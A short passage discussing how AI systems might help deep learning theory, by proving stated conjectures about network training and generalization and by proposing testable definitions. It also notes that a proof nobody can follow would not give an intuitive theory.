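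If proofs became easy to produce, they would help most where somebody has already stated the theorem. For example, Kunin and colleagues have a precise two-step description of how networks with very small starting weights learn, but no general proof that gradient descent follows it. An AI system could look for a proof or a counterexample without further guidance.

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a random network that fits its training data will usually generalize if a much smaller network could compute the right answers. Madhow and Wang later proved this for weights drawn from a continuous range. Nobody can prove that such a small network exists for photographs until someone describes photographs mathematically. Several of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list are at an earlier stage and still need definitions. They include how to define a feature and what kind of complexity,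 if any, networks minimize. Researchers would judge a definition by whether it led to accurate predictions.

AI systems may also become good at finding useful definitions. Conjectures about small networks are easy to test, because a program can train hundreds of them and measure every weight, so a system could propose definitions and discard the ones that fail. But a correct proof that nobody could follow would not be the intuitive theory that Simon and colleagues ask for. An engineer could still use its result to choose a learning rate, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular model would also need to know what the theorem assumes and whether the model and its data satisfy those assumptions.
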